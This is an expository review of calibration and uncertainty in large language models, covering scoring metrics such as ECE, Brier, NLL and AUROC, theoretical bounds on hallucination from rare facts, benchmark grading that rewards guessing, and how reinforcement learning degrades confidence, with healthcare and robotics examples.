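# Uncertainty and calibration in large language models that hallucinate, with evidence from healthcare and autonomous systems

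## What calibration and uncertainty mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use this method to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. They also produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as true ones. Because the wording gives readers little help in telling the two apart, researchers in uncertainty quantification try to give each answer a number that shows how far to trust it. Calibration is the best-known test of these numbers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

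A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, with a university and a year, and none got the title or the year right. The researchers attribute hallucinations to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

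The definition of hallucination covers unsupported statements as well as false ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates factual errors from failures to stay faithful to the prompt or the document supplied. A discharge summary that lists a drug missing from the patient's notes is a hallucination of the second kind, even if the patient takes the drug.

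### A probable sentence and a true one

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It may take the most probable token every time, or draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question can bring different answers. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

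$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a weighting of strings by their probability of occurring in a language. By this definition, the probability of an answer measures how likely the text is to occur, not how likely it is to be true. Length also lowers the probability. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a sentence a probability of 0.35 and twenty give it 0.12, though the longer sentence may be just as correct. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) traces a string's probability to its message and its grammaticality. Truth affects that probability only to the extent that people write true messages more often than false ones, so a popular medical myth can easily be more probable than its correction.

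*Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes a further problem, which is that different strings can express the same idea and split its probability between them. Suppose the right answer to a sum is ten cents. A model might give 0.25 to "10 cents", 0.20 to "ten cents", 0.15 to "a dime" and 0.40 to "5 cents". The right answer has a total probability of 0.60, but the most probable string is "5 cents", which is wrong.

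Older kinds of machine learning mostly avoid this difficulty. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and gives each one a probability, whereas a language model, as Kang and colleagues point out, has a practically unbounded set of possible answers and a new distribution at every token. A multiple-choice exam restores the fixed list, because the evaluator looks only at the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to one. Much of the evidence on calibration comes from multiple-choice tests because this is convenient, but the results may not carry over to free text, where there is no fixed list.

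Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being correct. It can come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a figure that the model writes out when asked (its stated confidence). Liang and colleagues distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which they define as the spread of the model's predictions. Unlike this spread, confidence can be checked against the facts. Low uncertainty does not always justify high confidence. In an arithmetic example that they ran on a small model, the repeated answers agreed with one another but were wrong, so a measure of spread in meaning would not have detected the error.

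### Scoring confidence

A system is calibrated when, for every confidence level $c$ that it uses, a share $c$ of the answers at that level is correct. No single answer can test this, because an answer is simply right or wrong. Evaluators therefore pool answers of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

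$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%. If 45 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that bin is 75% and the gap is 0.15. If 24 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 60% and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The absolute value discards the sign, so the ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident, as this one is, or underconfident.

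Two other scores do without bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages the penalty $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the system gave to the correct answer to question $i$. The Brier score averages the squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

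On a multiple-choice test, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the correct option. If only the confidence in the chosen answer is available, $p_i$ is $c_i$ when that answer is right and $1-c_i$ when it is wrong. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper, meaning that the expected score is best when the reported probability is the true one. They differ in how much they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1, but the NLL penalty has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1% and 9.2 when it gave 0.01%.

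A well-calibrated model can still give confidence scores that don't help identify its wrong answers. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

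The table scores four imaginary systems on 100 answers each, with ten equal-width bins for ECE and natural logarithms for NLL.

| System | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answers at 90% (45 right), 40 at 60% (24 right) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| The same answers, with 90% lowered to 75% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 100 answers at 70% (70 right) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
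| 70 right answers at 99%, 30 wrong ones at 98% | 0.29 | 0.288 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Lowering the first system's 90% confidence to 75% removes its miscalibration completely but does not change its AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The last system is the worst calibrated of the four, but a threshold between 98% and 99% would catch all its errors. A paper that reports only calibration or only ranking therefore leaves the other unknown, and this is common. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that test uncertainty scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures.

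### What the average hides

ECE depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose that half of a system's answers carry 95% confidence and are right 85% of the time, while the other half carry 85% confidence and are right 95% of the time. With five equal-width bins, both halves land in the top bin, where average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, the halves land in separate bins, and the ECE is 0.10.

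The choice of bins also changes the ECE of real systems, partly because their confidences bunch up. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to write a confidence between 0 and 100 after each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and it was right on 79% of those. For the same GPT-5.2 answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, and 0.102, twice as high, with twenty bins of equal width.

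Comparisons of ECE under the same binning rule are more reliable than absolute values. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computes the ECE of one model's published confidences under five binning rules and gets values from 0.133 to 0.156. Under every rule, both corrections it tests have a lower ECE than the published confidences, and they rank in the same order. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in another may therefore mean little unless both used the same rule.

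Some researchers choose the bins based on the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. No such method removes the problem entirely. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of a variant of ECE that squares the gaps is guaranteed to approach the true value without assumptions about the data.

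*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that high accuracy can also make a system's confidence scores look more useful than they are. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 97% confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 5% of answers that are wrong.

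Averaging over people is even riskier. Suppose a medical system gives 200 answers at 80% confidence, half about adults and half about children, and gets 90 right for the adults and 70 for the children. Overall, 160 of 200 are right, which is 80%, so the ECE is zero. Within each group, however, the error is 0.10, because the system is underconfident about adults and overconfident about children. A doctor who relied on the overall figure would trust the system too little with adults and too much with children. Computing the error separately for each group avoids this problem, but estimates from small groups are noisy. With 25 answers and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about 8 percentage points either way. Since ECE counts every gap as positive, this noise pushes it upwards.

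### Two sources of uncertainty

Low confidence can have different causes, which are usually divided into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the question or the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the stock example of a fair coin, where no amount of training can make a prediction of heads more than 50% likely to be right.

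A medical question that mentions only chest pain creates aleatoric uncertainty, because it fits several diagnoses and even a model trained on every textbook could not choose between them. The uncertainty is epistemic when a question fully describes a rare metabolic disease and may have one clear answer, but the model lacks that answer because its training text hardly covered the disease. A household robot faces both kinds of uncertainty. The instruction "bring me the cup" is ambiguous when there are two cups on the table, and a robot trained only with opaque cups may fail with a glass one.

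The line between the two moves with the information available. Add an electrocardiogram to the question about chest pain, and part of what looked irreducible becomes something that a better model could resolve. Liang and colleagues stress this relativity. Once the inputs and the class of models are fixed, however, there is an exact decomposition:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H[y \mid x, \theta]\bigr] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

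$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the average uncertainty that remains under each plausible setting of the weights. The second term, the mutual information, is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the predictions differ between settings. If two equally plausible settings both give a diagnosis a probability of 50%, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic, a difference that the averaged prediction alone doesn't show.

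The formula requires a probability distribution over weights, but ordinary training produces only one set of weights. Approximating this distribution for a model with billions of weights takes a great deal of computation, so some researchers do it only for the small matrices added by LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method.

Researchers still disagree about how useful this division is for language models. *Position* (2025) argues that forcing every uncertainty into one of two categories creates conflicts, particularly for agents, which are systems that act over many steps and can ask for missing information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) agrees that agents introduce sources of uncertainty the classical scheme does not fully capture, but keeps the distinction because the remedies differ. An agent should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but should search for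 a missing fact or hand the case to someone else. This difference seems a good enough reason to keep the two terms, even where nobody can measure the two quantities cleanly.

### Answering only some of the time

The simplest use of a confidence score is selective prediction, which means answering only when confidence is high enough and otherwise abstaining or passing the case on. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. (In conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers, "coverage" means something else: how often the set contains the right one.)

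For the first system in the table, the curve has two points. If the system answers everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 31%. If it answers only at 90% confidence, coverage falls to 60% and risk to 25%, so turning away 40 cases lowers risk by only six percentage points. A perfect ranking of the same answers would keep risk at zero up to 69% coverage, since 69 of the 100 answers are right. The model that attaches 70% to everything cannot do selective prediction because it has no basis for choosing which cases to drop, and dropping them at random leaves risk at 30%.

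Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores. A clinic that has a doctor review the least certain fifth of cases needs only good discrimination. Calibration becomes necessary when the threshold has to match an actual probability of error. If a wrong answer does 20 times the harm of a needless referral, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below one in 20, which corresponds to confidence above 95%. If the model is overconfident, that rule lets through more errors than the clinic expects.

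Average accuracy does not show which answers are wrong, and this matters most in medicine and autonomous systems. A system that is right 95% of the time could make its mistakes on minor questions or on drug doses. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that hallucinations in healthcare could threaten lives. If an answer is marked as doubtful, a clinician can check it before acting on it. A vehicle or a robot often acts without anyone reviewing its output, and its errors accumulate. If a machine gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time. To stop or call for help before making a mistake, it needs a signal of how uncertain each step is before taking it.

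## Why language models hallucinate

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a neural network to a huge collection of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they use instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant. Statistical theory explains why a base model makes up facts even if all its training text is true. The way assistants are usually graded helps explain why post-training has not solved the problem.

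### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow rules, as in arithmetic, so a model trained on enough sums can get a new one right. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, which a model cannot work out from their name or job if the date was missing from its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, puts a lower bound on how often a base model gets arbitrary facts wrong.

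The proof uses the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact will be one not already in the sample. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of facts that occur exactly once. This works because a fact taken at random from the sample can stand in for the next one, and it is new to the rest of the sample only if it occurred once.

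Suppose a training text contains 10,000 birthday statements. Of these, 2,000 concern people who appear once, and 8,000 concern 1,000 better-known people who appear eight times each. The monofact rate is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, which here is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. This differs from the share of people who appear once, which is two thirds. About 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same sources will therefore be new. A base model that matches the fresh text must also give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. The model has no reason to prefer any of the 365 possible dates for each of these people, so it is right once in 365 times. About 19.9% of its birthday statements are therefore false.

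The exact bound subtracts three corrections from the monofact rate:

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement, $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The ratio of true statements to false ones is at most $e^{-s}$, and the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\eta$.

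$\mathrm{Mis}$ measures a special kind of miscalibration. All possible statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated in this sense if it generates statements from each group as often as real text contains statements from that group, and spreads that probability evenly within the group. This property can be called "text calibration". It concerns what the model writes and involves no judgement of whether an answer is correct.

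The last two terms are often tiny. With a million documents and 99% certainty, the square root is about 0.006. The term with $e^{-s}$ is negligible for facts such as who ate what for lunch, where and when, because the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones. But birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the term comes to 0.82 at 99% certainty, and the bound gives no information when the monofact rate is 20%.

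Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. For 100 million training examples, a monofact rate of 20% and perfect text calibration, it gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% for birthdays. They also describe a text-calibrated model that errs at most 20.1% of the time on the same data, so the minimum can't be much higher.

Both results assume that the training examples are all true and are drawn independently from an unchanging source. The 2024 proof also assumes at most one fact per document, no prompt, and unseen statements that are all equally likely to be true. Real text breaks all of these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala expected most departures from them to make hallucination worse, but accepted that some, such as having several facts per document, might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

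The bound doesn't cover facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, or facts that the training text repeats. The second exclusion matters for invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Published articles usually appear many times online, in indexes, on their authors' web pages and in other papers, so their monofact rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala therefore suspected that invented references have another cause, such as a model too small to store every title.

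### From judging a statement to generating one

A low monofact rate does not guarantee a low error rate. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers errors of every kind by comparing writing a valid text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The judging test, called Is-It-Valid, draws half its items from the training distribution $p$, which contains only valid texts, and half at random from $E$. Any base model can take this test. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the probability that it gives to text $x$, and accept $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)$ exceeds $1/|E|$. The model's rate of generating errors, $\mathrm{err}$, then satisfies

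$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the model misjudges and $A$ is the set of texts that it accepts. The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of text miscalibration. It compares how often the model generates a text from $A$ with how often real text falls in $A$.

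The two halves of the test have equal weight, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts.

- Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as the share of errors that it accepts.
- The share of valid text that the model rejects differs by at most $\delta$ from the probability that it generates a text it would reject. Some of those texts may be valid, but each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for no more than $|V|/|E|$. The rest are errors.

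Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

In the birthday example, a text-calibrated model gives the correct date for 80% of the people and assigns a probability of 1/365 to each date for the rest. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies all of these dates as invalid, including the correct ones. It misclassifies only 20% of the valid half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.10. Each question has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or 0.005. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 19.5%, and the true rate is 19.9%.

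The same inequality also applies when the facts follow a pattern that the model is too crude to represent. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. After "was completely out of", it has no access to whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", so it gets the choice between "her mind" and "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Letter counting is a modern example. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. A better model can remove this kind of error, but not errors about facts that nobody wrote down, such as an unrecorded birthday.

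### Calibrated models that hallucinate

These theorems concern text calibration, a match between the texts that a model generates and the texts that people write. They don't contradict the usual complaint that models that hallucinate are badly calibrated, because that complaint is about confidence that doesn't match how often the answers are right.

The table compares three hypothetical models trained on text that gives a birthday for everyone. Each model knows 80% of the birthdays, and they differ only in how they treat the other 20%.

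| Treatment of the unknown 20% | False answers | Text miscalibration ($\delta$) | ECE of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a random date with a confidence of 1/365 | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Says that it does not know | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gives a random date, and puts 99% on every answer, known or not | 19.9% | 0 | 0.19 |

The model that gives random dates with a confidence of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated in both senses, but it still produces false birthdays. A model that writes "I don't know" avoids them all, but it departs from real text, which has a date there. According to the theorems, any model that avoids errors must depart from the text in this way. The third model is the one people complain about, because it gives readers no warning that its dates are random.

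Pretraining pushes a base model towards text calibration because its loss rewards matching the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article that restates the 2025 theorem, argue that an aligned model, by contrast, should not hallucinate and should therefore have poor text calibration. The theorem still allows such a model to attach accurate confidence to its answers.

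### Experiments with rare facts

Under the bound, hallucinations should rise with the monofact rate and fall if someone deliberately worsens text calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested both predictions on data for which they knew every true fact.

Their simplest experiment used film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated each record a random number of times to control the monofact rate, then drew 10,000 records to train a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before it. The trained model generated another 10,000 records. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts text miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too.

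They also fine-tuned four small language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on invented biographies with seven attributes such as birth date, college and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer one-off facts again hallucinated less.

Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened text calibration by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smaller T5 model, with a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, but it kept improving in a model trained without the repetition. In GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, and only repetition at the start of training reduced them, by 8 to 10%. The GPT-2 result probably applies better to most current chatbots because they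 share its basic design.

These results support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts more than its size. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the type of model and the data, and they warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. The invented biographies also contain almost nothing but arbitrary facts, so it is unclear whether repetition would harm tasks that depend on rules, such as arithmetic.

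### Can a model say anything new?

A model that only repeated its training text would never state a falsehood, provided that the text was true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, build on this observation. They define a model's innovation rate, $g(U)$, as the probability that it generates a statement absent from the training data. Every hallucination is an innovation, because all the training data are true. They prove that the reverse nearly holds as well. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

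$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen ones. With 1,000 true statements, 10 million unseen ones and 99% certainty, at least 99% of whatever the model adds to its training text is false.

The inequality of Das and Srivastava does not depend on the amount of training data, which closes a gap in the earlier work. Kalai and Vempala had one version of their bound that assumed less about how probability is spread over unseen facts, but its error term grew with the size of the training text, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucinations. When Das and Srivastava translate their inequality back into missing mass, however, the missing mass is divided by $K+1$. With 1,000 true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of only 0.02%,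 and the bound's other deductions lower that further. The result shows that hallucinations persist in this setting but is of little use for predicting how many there will be.

The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out generalization. A model that has learned to add can correctly write a sum that nobody has written before, and a doctor would want a medical model to apply known principles to a new patient. The experiments don't settle how much this matters. In one, Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and machine judges whether the output could pass as a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the rate of failures, but a text can pass as a review and still be false.

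### Causes that the theory leaves out

The proofs assume true training data, but large text collections contain errors, outdated statements and conspiracy theories, which base models reproduce. Kalai and colleagues reply that false data should only add to the errors they derive, and that post-training has reduced some common misconceptions. This is reasonable for a lower bound, but it means that the monofact rate cannot be used to estimate total error.

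Missing context is another cause. A user who asks about phones and means landlines may get a correct answer about mobile phones. In the theory, whether a response is an error depends only on the prompt, so the theory doesn't cover errors from this kind of aleatoric uncertainty. Prompts can also be unlike anything in the training data, or contain a false premise. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a request to name "the 15 Elves of San Salami", who do not exist.

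There is also no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given. When a model summarizes a patient's notes, for example, a checker could in principle compare every claim in the summary with the notes and remove the unsupported ones. These hallucinations come from weaknesses in the model or the software around it and do not depend on the monofact rate.

Kalai and colleagues argue in a post on OpenAI's website that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, although some people read the theorems as proof that they are. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would also be far less useful than a chatbot, so developers have to decide how much usefulness to give up to avoid errors.

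Connecting a model to a search engine helps because the model can look up facts that its training text mentioned once or not at all. But Das and Srivastava, who treat the search results as an extension of the training text, point out that the combined system can still make claims that go beyond both. A search may also find nothing, and the model must then either guess or give no answer.

### Grading that rewards guessing

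Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Post-training should have taught the model to abstain, and the researchers blame this failure largely on the tests developers use to compare models.

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. On a 100-question test, two models might both be able to answer 60 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. The model that guesses averages 64 points with 36 errors, and ranks above the model that abstains, which scores 60 with no errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded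 answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

The remedy that they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \;\iff\; p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \;\iff\; p > t$$

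For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2. If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At 70%, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Without it, a model can't reliably set the right level of caution, which depends on the use. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, whereas an overstated weight limit for a lift could kill someone. With the penalty stated, the same model can answer at lower confidence on a quiz than it would where errors are dangerous, and an evaluator can check whether it abstains more as the penalty rises.

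The *Nature* article tries a version of this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have left it out. They then stated in each question how much credit abstaining would earn: 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points, against 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These rewards create the same incentives as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. The models abstained more often when abstaining earned more, and the safeguard improved the score of every model at every level. (With no reward, where abstaining makes no sense, it picked the better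 of two answers instead.)

Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 on the equivalent penalty scale, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models were overconfident in the ordinary sense, even though every question stated the scoring rule.

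The experiment shows that the choice of score can discourage a useful safeguard. This incentive plausibly contributes to hallucination, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because nobody trained a model under each of the two grading rules and compared the results. Developers also use measures other than public benchmarks, and their customers complain about false answers, both of which may weaken the incentive.

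### How often current models guess

A model can raise its accuracy by guessing, even when most of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA because it answered almost every question, but it got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Hallucination rates also differ widely among models released in 2026. The blog Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. These seem to be shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. They cannot be shares of all questions, because the blog also puts GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57%, and 86% and 57% add up to more than 100%. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and declined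 to answer only about 6%.

The exact figures deserve little weight because the blog is a secondary source and all three models have successors. The figures also come from a test of difficult facts. A model that guesses on 86% of the questions it can't answer may rarely be asked such questions in everyday use, but it would be asked them more often in a specialized field such as rare diseases, where many facts appear only once or twice in the training text.

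## How post-training and fine-tuning distort confidence

Pretraining tends to give a base model probabilities that match real frequencies, but later training often makes them less accurate. Reinforcement learning usually rewards right answers regardless of the model's confidence. Fine-tuning on a small dataset keeps raising confidence even after the model gets every training answer right.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

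Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over real texts $x$. Kalai and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why this favours text calibration. As before, $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of texts whose probability under the model exceeds the threshold $1/|E|$. Multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The loss becomes

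$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr), \qquad \left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

so $\delta$ is the size of the slope at $s = 1$. Suppose the model gives $A$ a total probability of 0.70, but only 60% of real text falls in it. The slope is 0.10, and a smaller $s$ lowers the loss. The best value is $s = 0.64$, which brings the total down to 0.60 and cuts the loss by 0.023. If such a cheap improvement is still available, training has not finished. Once training reaches a local minimum, a network flexible enough to make this adjustment should have a $\delta$ near zero.

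A small $\delta$ is a weaker property than a low ECE because $\delta$ only compares totals at a single threshold. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, and it rains on 75% of the days in each half. All the forecasts are above 50%, and their average matches the frequency of rain exactly, but each is wrong by 15 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15. A model that gives every possible text the same probability also has a $\delta$ of zero, although it has learned nothing.

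Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to every confidence level and to the meaning of answers. They sample 50 answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If that share is 70% on a set of questions but the largest group's answer is right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of every string in that group would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, at any confidence level, would reduce the loss.

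The proof doesn't guarantee that pretraining finds these adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to when the model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. Their results from more than 650 experiments fit this expectation. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Base models that reasoned through maths problems before answering were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it came up in well under 100% of the 50 attempts.

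### What reinforcement learning changes

Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right 40% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, 0.67. Moving to 0.99 and 0.01 would raise the loss to 1.85. Reinforcement learning that awards one point for a right answer instead favors always giving the first answer, which earns 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.52 for sampling at 0.6 and 0.4. This training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

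OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes histograms of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, but the later version was noticeably less so. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were both trained with cross-entropy. They were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This suggests that changing the training objective harms calibration more than instruction tuning itself does, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

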